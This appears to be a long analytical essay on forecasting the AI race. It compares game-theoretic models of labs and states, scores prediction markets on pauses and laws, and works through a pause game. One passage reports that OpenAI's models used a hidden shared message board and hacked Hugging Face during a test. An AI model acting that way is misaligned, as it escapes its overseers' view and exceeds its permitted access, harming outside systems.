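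One paper on the AI race compares two strategies for a pair of firms. When racing, both firms always go at full speed. When pacing, firms that are level on the safety line advance along it together, and a firm slightly ahead there waits for the other to catch up. The paper summarizes the danger in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety line the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

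Suppose a firm's profits rise by α for each unit of its own capability and fall by β for each unit of its rival's.

| Effective hazard | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

A firm that races moves faster than safety research by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β for each extra unit of capability. This rate sets the lower cutoff, the hazard above which both are worse off racing together than pacing together. But if its rival races, a firm loses β whatever it does, so it weighs only its own gain of α against the hazard. It therefore keeps racing until the hazard exceeds the higher cutoff.

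In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Relative to a firm's initial rate of profit, pacing together is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.345. Both firms prefer to pace together, but a firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. This is the pause game again, with payoffs derived from profits and risk instead of invented. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range of hazards in which equilibrium reasoning doesn't determine whether firms race or pace is wider when the firms do each other more harm.

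The model's predictions about change are easier to check than its predictions about levels. Faster safety research, a higher hazard or more patient firms all favour pacing. For example, if the hazard above the safety line is a constant 0.9 and safety research speeds up from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff falls to 0.8 and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If safety research speeds up only to 0.54, both equilibria remain, so firms that were racing could keep racing.

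Even these predictions are hard to test. There is no agreed measure of progress in safety research, and the firms' starting position matters, since a leader far above the safety line races forever even in the pacing equilibrium. Behaviour also may not change sharply at a cutoff, just as it didn't in Domingos and Han's AI-race experiment.

The cutoffs also apply only when each firm's speed depends on the firms' current positions, not on how they got there. When firms can respond to past conduct, low risk makes racing the only outcome if they also discount the future heavily enough, but the example's discount rate is too low for that result.

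Fudenberg and Koh also consider labs that hide their newest models. In this version of the model, each AI model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that labs could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, track their internal progress.

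More transparency never hurts in this model, whereas it sometimes does in *Racing to Ruin*. The main reason is that each firm here knows its rival has ordinary payoffs, so it doesn't need to wait for proof that the rival is the kind of firm that can stop. The forecast effect of a monitoring agreement between two labs therefore depends on how much they already trust each other. If each is confident that the other would slow down when that was in its interest, both models suggest that monitoring will help.

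### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) appears to give a much more precise forecast. In its model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. If a common rule set the pace for all three, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe along the way would be 75% in the race and 6% under the rule.

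The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on making models more capable, then chooses the remaining numbers so that this is an equilibrium.

The calculation starts from what a lab gains and loses by finishing a month sooner. At 50%, the total hazard over the period would rise by 0.083 if all three labs finished a month sooner, and by a third of that, or about 0.0275, if only one did. That lab would gain 0.0025 from getting its payoff earlier. On these two considerations alone, it would slow down until it spent only 0.33% of its computing power on research.

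To keep the lab at 50% in the model, a commercial prize has to add another 0.025 a month to the value of moving faster. A lab is more likely to win this prize if it finishes ahead of its rivals. The gain from a month's head start is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, and κ is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. With three labs and an assumed π of 0.5, κ must be 0.075. A year's lead then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

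Gan chose this value of κ to make the model match the assumed research share, rather than estimating it from data on how often leading companies keep their customers. If Gan had assumed a different share, κ and the speed would have been different too.

| Assumed research share | Fitted κ | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.061 | 22 months | 66% |
| 50% | 0.075 | 18 months | 75% |
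| 75% | 0.082 | 16 months | 79% |

The racing speed is therefore an input, so it would not confirm the model if labs did take 18 months. Gan describes the paper's numbers as a scenario, labels each one as assumed, imposed or fitted, and notes that the calibration target largely determines the share of the race attributed to the prize.

The fitting can fail, so some views are incompatible with this account of the race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ works, because labs would spend more than 50% on research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask specifically about a full-speed race, but someone who thinks such a race carries that risk can't use these numbers to explain it. The fitting also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.

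The 69-month figure follows from the model, since nobody fitted the model to produce it. That pace would maximize the three labs' combined payoff, which leaves out their customers and everyone else who might die in a catastrophe, so a regulator might choose a quite different one. The figure also depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, Gan's formula gives a common rule of about 48 months. If the chance is 75% but the rule may delay the labs by at most a year, the best pace is 30 months, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

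An independent measurement of κ would turn the model into a forecast. An analyst could estimate κ from past contests between technology companies, work out the research share it implies, and compare that with what the labs spend. The race takes 29 months with half the fitted value of κ and 15 months with twice that value. With κ fixed, the race takes 28 months with two labs and 15 with four. This effect of adding labs assumes that each lab contributes a smaller share of the total hazard when there are more of them. If each lab's own hazard stays the same, adding labs can make each of them slow down.

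Some of Gan's conclusions don't depend on the exact numbers. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race. This follows directly from treating the accord as an agreement that leaves each lab free to choose its research share.

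In the model, labs that immediately published every finding would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs, and so increase the hazard at every one of them. Real labs publish only some of their findings, and after a delay, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who would also read them.

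### Two models of states

Fear of catastrophe can stop a race in some models of rival states but not in others. It can't in a model that David Tan first presented in December 2025. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, from May 2026, both states pause if the harm from a catastrophe would be large enough.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares a state that deploys a powerful AI first with one that lets its rival do so. The payoffs are

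- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of a system that works safely, π is the chance that it does, S is the follower's share of the benefits, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and I is the cost of deployment. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it disappears when a state compares them.

Suppose V is 10, π is 0.8, S is 0, D is 100 and I is 1. The leader gets 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the follower gets −20, so each state would rather lead than follow, even though leading leaves it worse off than if nobody had deployed. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −193 and −200, so leading is still better by 7. The range of conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region", grows as D rises.

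The result depends on what the state thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares leading only with following, because he assumes the race is already under way and the rival will deploy if the state does not. Suppose instead that both states can wait, and that each gets a payoff of 0 if they do. If both deploy at once, suppose each is equally likely to end up as leader or follower.

| | State B waits | State B deploys |
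|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −13 |
| **State A deploys** | −13, −20 | −16.5, −16.5 |

"Both wait" is now an equilibrium alongside "both deploy". A larger D makes deploying against a waiting rival worse, so the prospect of catastrophe does deter a state that expects its rival to wait. Tan acknowledges that mutual restraint is stable in an earlier model from RAND, an American research institute, when a catastrophe would be harmful enough. He replies that the RAND model describes states before a race begins, while his describes states that are already racing. But his model takes as given whether a rival will deploy anyway, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

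The cancellation also requires both states' systems to be equally safe. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. Following is worth −30, and the advantage of leading rises from 7 to 17. If it thinks the rival's chance is 0.9, following is worth −10 and the state would rather let the rival go first. Tan discusses the first case, in which the states most afraid of catastrophe hurry the most. The second case follows from the same formula, so here too the prediction depends on a state's subjective probability that its rival's system is safe.

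In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can reduce the danger on its own by pausing. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does win, there is no risk of catastrophe. If the winner was racing, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to it.

In one case, two equally capable states compete, the winner takes everything, and there is moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. According to their formulas, both states race if C is below about 0.76, and both pause if it is above about 2.16. Between those values, either outcome is an equilibrium. If C is 1.5, for example, each state gets 0.5 when both pause and 0.2 when both race, while a state that races alone gets 0.42 and its paused rival gets 0.17.

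Changing one assumption would make the two models agree. If the chance of catastrophe in the moratorium model stayed at 15% whatever either state did, C would reduce every payoff by the same amount and cancel out, as D does in Tan's model. Racing would then always be better, because it raises a state's chance of winning. A forecaster choosing between the models should therefore ask whether a government believes that slowing its own programme would make a catastrophe less likely. A government would not believe this if it thought its rival would build the same dangerous system a few months later.

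Another assumption is that when both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk and no loss from the delay. This makes the moratorium look easier than it probably is. Suppose instead that a joint pause means nobody builds the technology and each state gets 0, and that a state racing alone is certain to win. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so a joint pause is stable only if C is at least 5.67, instead of 0.76. Someone who counts human extinction as thousands of times worse than winning is good would still expect a pause, but a government concerned mainly with losing control of some important systems might not.

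### Whether a warning would slow the race

Both papers that model states cite recent history as support. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes since 2023 as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which in their model brings a moratorium closer. Each model can also explain the evidence cited for the other. In the moratorium model, states might race because C is still too low or because they are stuck in the worse of two equilibria. In Tan's model, governments could grow more worried without slowing down.

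The fact that labs are racing is therefore weak evidence for any one of the models in this section over another. Racing is an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's models when the hazard or the firms' trust is low or intermediate, and Gan assumed a racing speed.

The response to an accident would be more informative. Tan predicts that a serious but survivable disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Roussel and colleagues would expect a pause to become more likely if the accident made governments fear catastrophe more. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, racing can stop being an equilibrium if firms learn that the hazard is higher than they had thought. In the variant of *Racing to Ruin* where existing systems stay dangerous, an accident that revealed a high but constant background risk would make the race longer.

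These predictions differ enough that an accident could be evidence against some of them, if forecasters write them down beforehand. Forecasters would have to say how large a slowdown they expect and how soon, since otherwise someone defending a model could explain almost any response by an unmeasured change in perceived risk. They would also need to separate the labs' own decisions from the responses of regulators, insurers and customers, because all of these models predict that a lab would slow down if a government shut down its data centre.

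## Forecasts of labs and governments against what they did

In 2025 and 2026, AI labs and the US government made several decisions that people had published arguments or probabilities about in advance. The record is smaller and messier than a laboratory experiment's, but it covers the actors that AI policy forecasters want to predict.

Most scored forecasts about AI concern what the technology can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of benchmark scores, company revenue, use of AI at work and results in mathematics. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert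 AI Panel*, seems to have underestimated progress as well. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd notes that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

Mistakes about AI capabilities can cause errors in forecasts of what a board or legislature will decide, although these results don't show how well anyone predicts those decisions. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to first do serious damage in 2029 and Congress to act a year later. If the damage comes in 2026, the forecast for Congress will be three years late even if the forecaster is right about how long Congress takes to respond.

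The annual State of AI Report makes predictions for the coming year, some of which concern actors' choices, and later grades them itself. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so the 48% hit rate could reflect either overconfidence or a preference for bold predictions.

### Questions about pauses, laws and commitments

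Several forecasting sites have asked directly what labs and governments would choose to do. In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024), Metaculus users estimated the chance of such an announcement before 2026. Only a pause for safety reasons, on all runs above a certain size, would count. Manifold traders, who bet with play money, answered the same question in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* included one on whether the United States would pass a law regulating AI before 2026.

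Other questions run into 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) gives a real-money market's forecast from 10 October. The broader contract in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* covers four labs until the end of the year. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* concerns a safety commitment, and Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* concerns a law.

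| Choice | Deadline | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a safety pause on all large training runs | End of 2025 | Metaculus 2.5%, later 0.3%; Manifold 12% | No |
| US passes a federal law regulating AI | End of 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative 1% | No |
| Anthropic pauses AI training | End of October 2026 | Polymarket 40% | Apparently no |
| One of four labs pauses any research, training or development for safety reasons | End of 2026 | Solflare 13% in June 2026 | Open |
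| Chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to specific limits on AI autonomy | End of 2026 | Metaculus 15% in September 2025, later 10% | Open |
| Federal law overrides state AI laws | 3 January 2027 | Manifold 38% in November 2025 | Open |
| OpenAI announces cooperation with a rival to ease the race | By 2027 | Manifold 62% in May 2025 | Open |

The first two sets of forecasts did very well. On the Good Judgment Project's Brier scale, where lower is better, Metaculus's 2.5% scored about 0.001, Manifold's 12% scored 0.03 and RAND's 1% scored 0.0002. But someone who assumed nothing would change would have scored a perfect zero on both questions. The RAND forecast was still 1% with 25 days left, when a new law would have been very surprising.

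Metaculus has resolved two more questions about choices. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they detected dangerous capabilities, and none did. The other question was whether the US would restrict compute, the computing power used for AI, before 2026, and it did not. Of these nine questions, five have passed their deadlines and none clearly came out Yes. Until some do, we can't tell from this record whether forecasters can predict a change.

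Metaculus also asked when AI would be able to develop AI software, conditional on the outcome of the compute question. The forecast was July 2028 if the US restricted compute and April 2027 if it didn't, so the dozen forecasters apparently expected a restriction to cause a delay of about 15 months. The US imposed no restriction, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and the 15-month estimate can't be checked.

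### Congress and state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. As the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts, supporters cut the ban to five years, added exceptions and tied it to broadband funding. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the ban. A second attempt failed in December, which Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, took as a sign that the industry's campaign was failing.

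Between the two attempts, the industry's allies launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In August 2025 Shakeel Hashim of Transformer wrote that he expected the fund to spend heavily on politicians to discourage regulation. A forecaster who expected legislators to respond to that incentive would have given a federal ban on state laws a higher probability. In November, Manifold's traders put the chance of a ban by January 2027 at 38%, but the market was very thin, so the number is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

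The fund's money hasn't had the expected effect. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the fund had reported no new donations for a quarter, and groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Their explanation is that voters want regulation. They gave this explanation after both attempts had failed, though a forecaster could have considered voters in 2025. The hard part was judging whether a senator would care more about voters or donors, and a list of incentives doesn't settle that.

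The 99–1 vote also makes the first result look easier to predict than it was. Supporters were still bargaining over the length and terms of the ban shortly before the vote, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to lose by 98 votes. A lopsided vote can follow a close contest because legislators often abandon a proposal once it is clearly going to fail.

The State of AI Report predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. In his order of 11 December 2025, he instead directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. The report was right about his aim and partly wrong about his method, and its prediction about the Supreme Court is unresolved.

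### Offers to slow down if others do

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. The pause game can account for both decisions, though they seem to go in opposite directions. A lab in that game gains from pausing only if it expects its rival to pause, so it has good reason to offer a joint pause and to avoid promising to pause alone.

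*Racing to the Precipice* had made part of this argument in 2016, when it argued that competition pushes teams to give up safety. But it gave no date, and it can't easily explain why Anthropic made the commitments, since the labs were already competing then. A forecaster who relied on it would have been wrong for as long as the commitments lasted, though right about February 2026. None of the nine questions covered a lab weakening its own safety policy, so there is no probability to compare with the argument.

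Support for slowing down grew over the summer. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. In August the Institute for Progress, a think tank, listed Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic among those who had publicly suggested they would support managing the pace. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown.

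Such statements, like a promise to pause in the two-lab game, are weak evidence of what a lab will do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a lab would join a pause, and thinks its leader would express support with probability 0.9 if the lab is willing to join and 0.6 if it isn't. A statement of support then raises the odds from 1:4 to 1.5:4, a probability of about 27%. If making the statement disadvantaged the lab, the leader of an unwilling lab would be less likely to make it, and the forecaster should raise the probability by more.

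Incidents are another explanation for the change in mood. OpenAI's models had spent months using a shared message board, which the company discovered only after the models hacked another firm, Hugging Face, during a test. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned about this. A forecaster could therefore have expected more support for pacing by September without any equilibrium model. But Hassabis had made his offer in January, before these events became known, so they can't fully explain the change.

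### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor them, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

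In *2028* (2026), published in May, Anthropic argued from incentives that if Chinese labs drew level with American ones, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments could become reluctant to encourage responsible development, for fear of falling behind. A voluntary accord with no penalties is roughly what such a government would choose. But Anthropic thought American labs were still at least several months ahead, so its argument didn't clearly apply to the situation in September. It was also calling for tighter chip export controls, and a warning about a close race helped its case.

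The companies' own requests would have been a poor guide to the accord's terms. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic had published eight days apart. OpenAI's was most specific about overriding state laws and much vaguer about how to measure danger or who would assess it. Anthropic's asked for government testing like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. The accord neither overrides state laws nor requires such testing, and its terms are much closer to what Trump wanted, which was for the companies to police themselves.

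Forecasters predicted the general picture better than specific events. At a workshop, Metaculus forecasters and subject specialists thought meaningful US policy action before 2027 was unlikely, but that an AI incident would make it more likely. Several incidents followed, and the administration responded with a voluntary agreement. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team behind AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, also thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone built an automated research engineer. The team has run more than 30 exercises in which participants act out the decisions of labs and governments. These resemble the role-playing that did so well in Green's studies, but they start from April 2027, so their results can't be checked yet.

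No question in the table was about an accord like this one, and judges could disagree about whether it counts for some of them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might count as OpenAI cooperating with its rivals. They also agreed that companies should keep their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, which a generous judge might call a specific limit on autonomy. The heads of Google and Meta both signed, but OpenAI's chief executive didn't, because Brockman signed for the company.

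People immediately disagreed about what the accord meant. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Gan's conclusion that the accord won't slow the race also came afterwards, and two months of the labs' conduct is too little to test that prediction.

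### Anthropic delays a training run

The hardest case for the incentive-based argument came on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had published a second part to his September essay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he considered six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

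Anthropic itself had said in a May paper that a close race would discourage this kind of caution. In August the Institute for Progress had worried that competitive pressure would keep companies from investing in monitoring and control. A forecast based on their arguments would have put a low probability on a delay that no agreement, law or incident had prompted, though neither had said that a lab would never slow down.

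The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than Amodei suggests. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It held up one large training run for six weeks, but smaller-scale research continued, so progress didn't stop. However, Anthropic also made another sacrifice. A reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety work.

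A defender of the racing models could say that the models rule out a long unilateral pause but not a short delay. Or Anthropic might have slowed first in the hope that its rivals would notice and follow, as a firm sometimes does in *Racing to Ruin*. Both explanations are possible, but they are easy to produce now that the delay has happened. They would count as predictions only if someone had said in advance how long a delay a lab would accept, or that Anthropic would move first.

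Traders on the prediction markets seem to have noticed that something was changing. Their 13% forecast in June covered four labs until the end of the year, while their 40% forecast in October covered one lab for three weeks. But Amodei dated the delay from November, apparently a few weeks too late for the October forecast, which received a Brier score of 0.32. Someone who had ruled out a pause would have scored better on that question, despite having a worse idea of what Anthropic was about to do.

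The 13% forecast may do much worse. The contract pays out if a lab pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons", with The New York Times as the source for the outcome. StanislavKrym's headline describes the delay as a pause, but in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently didn't consider the delay a pause. If the delay counts, 13% scores 1.51, and its average with Metaculus's 2.5%, RAND's 1% and Polymarket's 40% is 0.46, barely better than the 0.5 for always saying 50%. If it doesn't count and no other lab pauses in December, 13% scores 0.03 and the average is 0.09, which is excellent.

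### Who decides inside a lab or a government

The two-lab game gives each lab one set of payoffs and one belief about its rival, but people within a real lab want different things. At OpenAI, Altman was open to pacing while Brockman was funding a campaign against regulation. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A company could favour a slowdown by agreement and still oppose regulation. But a forecaster would expect different behaviour if they inferred OpenAI's payoffs from Altman's statements than if they inferred them from Brockman's donations or the staff's warnings.

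The person who speaks for an organisation can also leave it. By August, the Institute for Progress was describing Hassabis as Google DeepMind's former chief executive. His answer in January was evidence about what he would do, but only weak evidence about his successor.

Sometimes no single set of payoffs fits a divided lab. Suppose three equally powerful groups rank three options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
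|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Pause | Slow down | Race |
| Product managers | Slow down | Race | Pause |
| Investors | Race | Pause | Slow down |

The investors might rank slowing down last because they think it would lose customers without solving the safety problem. Two of the three groups prefer pausing to slowing down, two prefer slowing down to racing, and two prefer racing to pausing. No set of utilities can represent these majority preferences, because pausing would need a higher utility than slowing down, slowing down a higher utility than racing, and racing a higher utility than pausing.

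The lab's choice then depends on the order of the votes. If the chair first has the groups vote between slowing down and racing, slowing down wins and then loses to pausing. If the first vote is between pausing and slowing down, pausing wins and then loses to racing. A forecaster needs to know who sets the agenda, which doesn't appear in a payoff table for "the lab". An equilibrium model can treat the groups as separate players, but it then needs each group's payoffs and beliefs, and the rules of the meeting.

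Governments are even more divided. Trump was telling AI companies to police themselves, but Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. That same month, the federal government's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and began work on a system for reporting incidents. Someone who modelled the United States as a single player that had chosen self-regulation would not have predicted the lawsuits.

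A forecaster who treats a government as a single actor will tend to overestimate the chance of a new law and underestimate the chance that some part of the government acts without one. A law needs several approvals. Suppose a bill must pass the House, the Senate and the president, and each would approve it with probability 0.7. If their decisions are independent, the bill becomes law with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. A lawsuit needs only one willing official. If each of 50 attorneys general has a 5% chance of suing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one sues is 92%. Neither number would be exact in practice, because officials influence one another. The eight who sued in October, for example, acted together.

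Basing a probability on an organisation's past conduct avoids some of this work, because past decisions already reflect the organisation's internal arguments and voting rules. The probability becomes unreliable when the balance between the groups changes. Anthropic's record up to February 2026 showed it moving away from unilateral pauses, but nine months later it delayed a training run on its own. In such cases, a forecaster would probably learn more from finding out who inside the company had gained influence than from refining the payoff table or the base rate.

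## One forecast made both ways

The two-lab pause game is small enough that we can forecast it with both methods and compare the answers. The payoffs, probabilities and risks below are invented.

Suppose an outside forecaster has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The risk is 2% if both labs pause and 10% if either races.

### Independent or matching choices

The simplest risk model gives each lab its own chance node. With no reason to favour either choice, the forecaster gives each lab a 1/2 chance of pausing and multiplies the probabilities. Both labs pause with probability 1/4, both race with probability 1/4, and only one races with probability 1/2. The total risk is 1/4 × 2% + 3/4 × 10% = 8%.

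A forecaster who expects the labs to reach a pure equilibrium expects both to pause or both to race. If these two outcomes are equally likely, each lab still pauses with probability 1/2, but neither races alone. The risk is then 1/2 × 2% + 1/2 × 10% = 6%.

| How the choices are related | Both pause | One races alone | Both race | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8% |
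| Match 80% of the time | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.8% |
| Always match | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Never match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

The labs might never make the same choice if, for example, there were only enough chips for one of them to race. In every row each lab pauses half the time, so a forecaster could give the right probability for each lab and still get the risk wrong.

She also can't fix the independent model by always lowering its answer. Suppose the risk is 10% if both labs race and 2% otherwise. The overall risk is then 4% if the labs choose independently and 6% if their choices match.

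The forecaster can fix the model with conditional probabilities, by drawing A's chance node first and then giving B a separate probability of pausing on each branch. In the independent model, both probabilities are 1/2. If the labs always match, B pauses with probability 1 where A pauses and 0 where A races. A tree of chance nodes can therefore represent the equilibrium forecast exactly. Equilibrium reasoning gives the forecaster a reason to choose those conditional probabilities.

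These probabilities describe what A's choice indicates about B's, which may differ from what A's choice causes B to do. Suppose the labs make the same choice only because both react to the same news. If a regulator orders A to pause and B never hears about it, B will still pause only half the time, and the risk will be 6%. Someone who used the estimate from the branch where A pauses would expect 2%.

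The dependence is harder to estimate with more labs, because six labs that each pause or race have 64 possible joint outcomes. Banks and colleagues describe a way to learn the probabilities from past joint choices. The forecaster gives each combination a small starting count, adds one whenever it occurs, and divides each count by the total. Suppose two labs have both paused three times and both raced twice, and lab A has raced alone once. With a starting count of 1 for each of the four combinations, the probability of a joint pause is (1 + 3)/10, or 0.4. With many rivals, Banks and colleagues suggest assuming conditional independence to reduce computation. That assumption is safe only if the forecaster has conditioned on whatever makes the labs act alike.

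### A new rule

Now suppose a regulator restricts sales by any lab that raced while its rival paused, which cuts the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 1.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Lab A races** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is still worth 4p. Racing is now worth p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. Pausing is better when p is above 2/5, down from 2/3 before the rule.

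To forecast A's choice, the forecaster needs to know A's p. Suppose she doesn't know it and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before the rule, a third of the values were above the threshold, so A paused with probability 1/3. With the rule, three-fifths are above it, so A pauses with probability 3/5.

B may reason about A in the same way. Before the rule, B gives A a 1/3 chance of pausing. B then expects 1.33 from pausing and 2.33 from racing, so it races. Under the rule, B gives A a 3/5 chance of pausing. It now expects 2.4 from pausing and 1.4 from racing, so it pauses.

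B switches from racing to pausing only because both its payoffs and its expectations have changed. If it faced the new payoffs but still gave A a 1/3 chance of pausing, racing would be worth 1.67 and pausing 1.33. If it gave A a 3/5 chance of pausing but the rule applied only to A, racing would be worth 2.6 and pausing 2.4. B would race in both cases.

The table gives the risk of catastrophe, which is again 2% if both labs pause and 10% otherwise. The p of a lab with an "unknown belief" could be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other lab's p.

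| How the labs reason | Risk before the rule | Risk after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both have unknown beliefs | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| One has an unknown belief and the other anticipates this | 10% | 5.2% |
| Each assumes the other has an unknown belief | 10% | 2% |

So the same rule could reduce the risk by 2 percentage points or by 8, depending on how the labs think about each other. An analyst who assumed that each lab would keep pausing as often as before would predict no reduction.

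The list of equilibria doesn't predict the switch either. "Both pause" and "both race" are equilibria before and after the rule, and in the mixed equilibrium the probability of pausing moves the wrong way, from 2/3 to 2/5. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection includes a calculation much like B's, so a game theorist who accepts the theory would expect the switch. But that prediction depends on an assumption about what the labs believe before they start reasoning about each other.

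### The Lucas critique

Economists know the analyst's mistake from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Lucas argued that people's past behaviour reflects the choices that were best for them under the policies of the time. When a policy changes, the best choices change too, and so do the statistical relationships that economists estimated from past data.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Many economic models of the time implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In his explanation, a seller who sees the price of his product rise can't tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising. The seller attributes part of the increase to higher demand for his product, so he produces more. Output therefore rises when inflation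 is higher than sellers *expected*.

Suppose inflation averages 2%, and each percentage point above that raises output by 0.5%. In a year with 5% inflation, output is 1.5% above its trend. A government that saw this in the data might aim for 5% every year. Once sellers expected 5%, output would return to its trend, but inflation would stay at 5%. The old 1/3 frequency of pausing in the pause game is like the 0.5% here. Both were accurate under the old policy but are of little use for predicting what happens under the new one.

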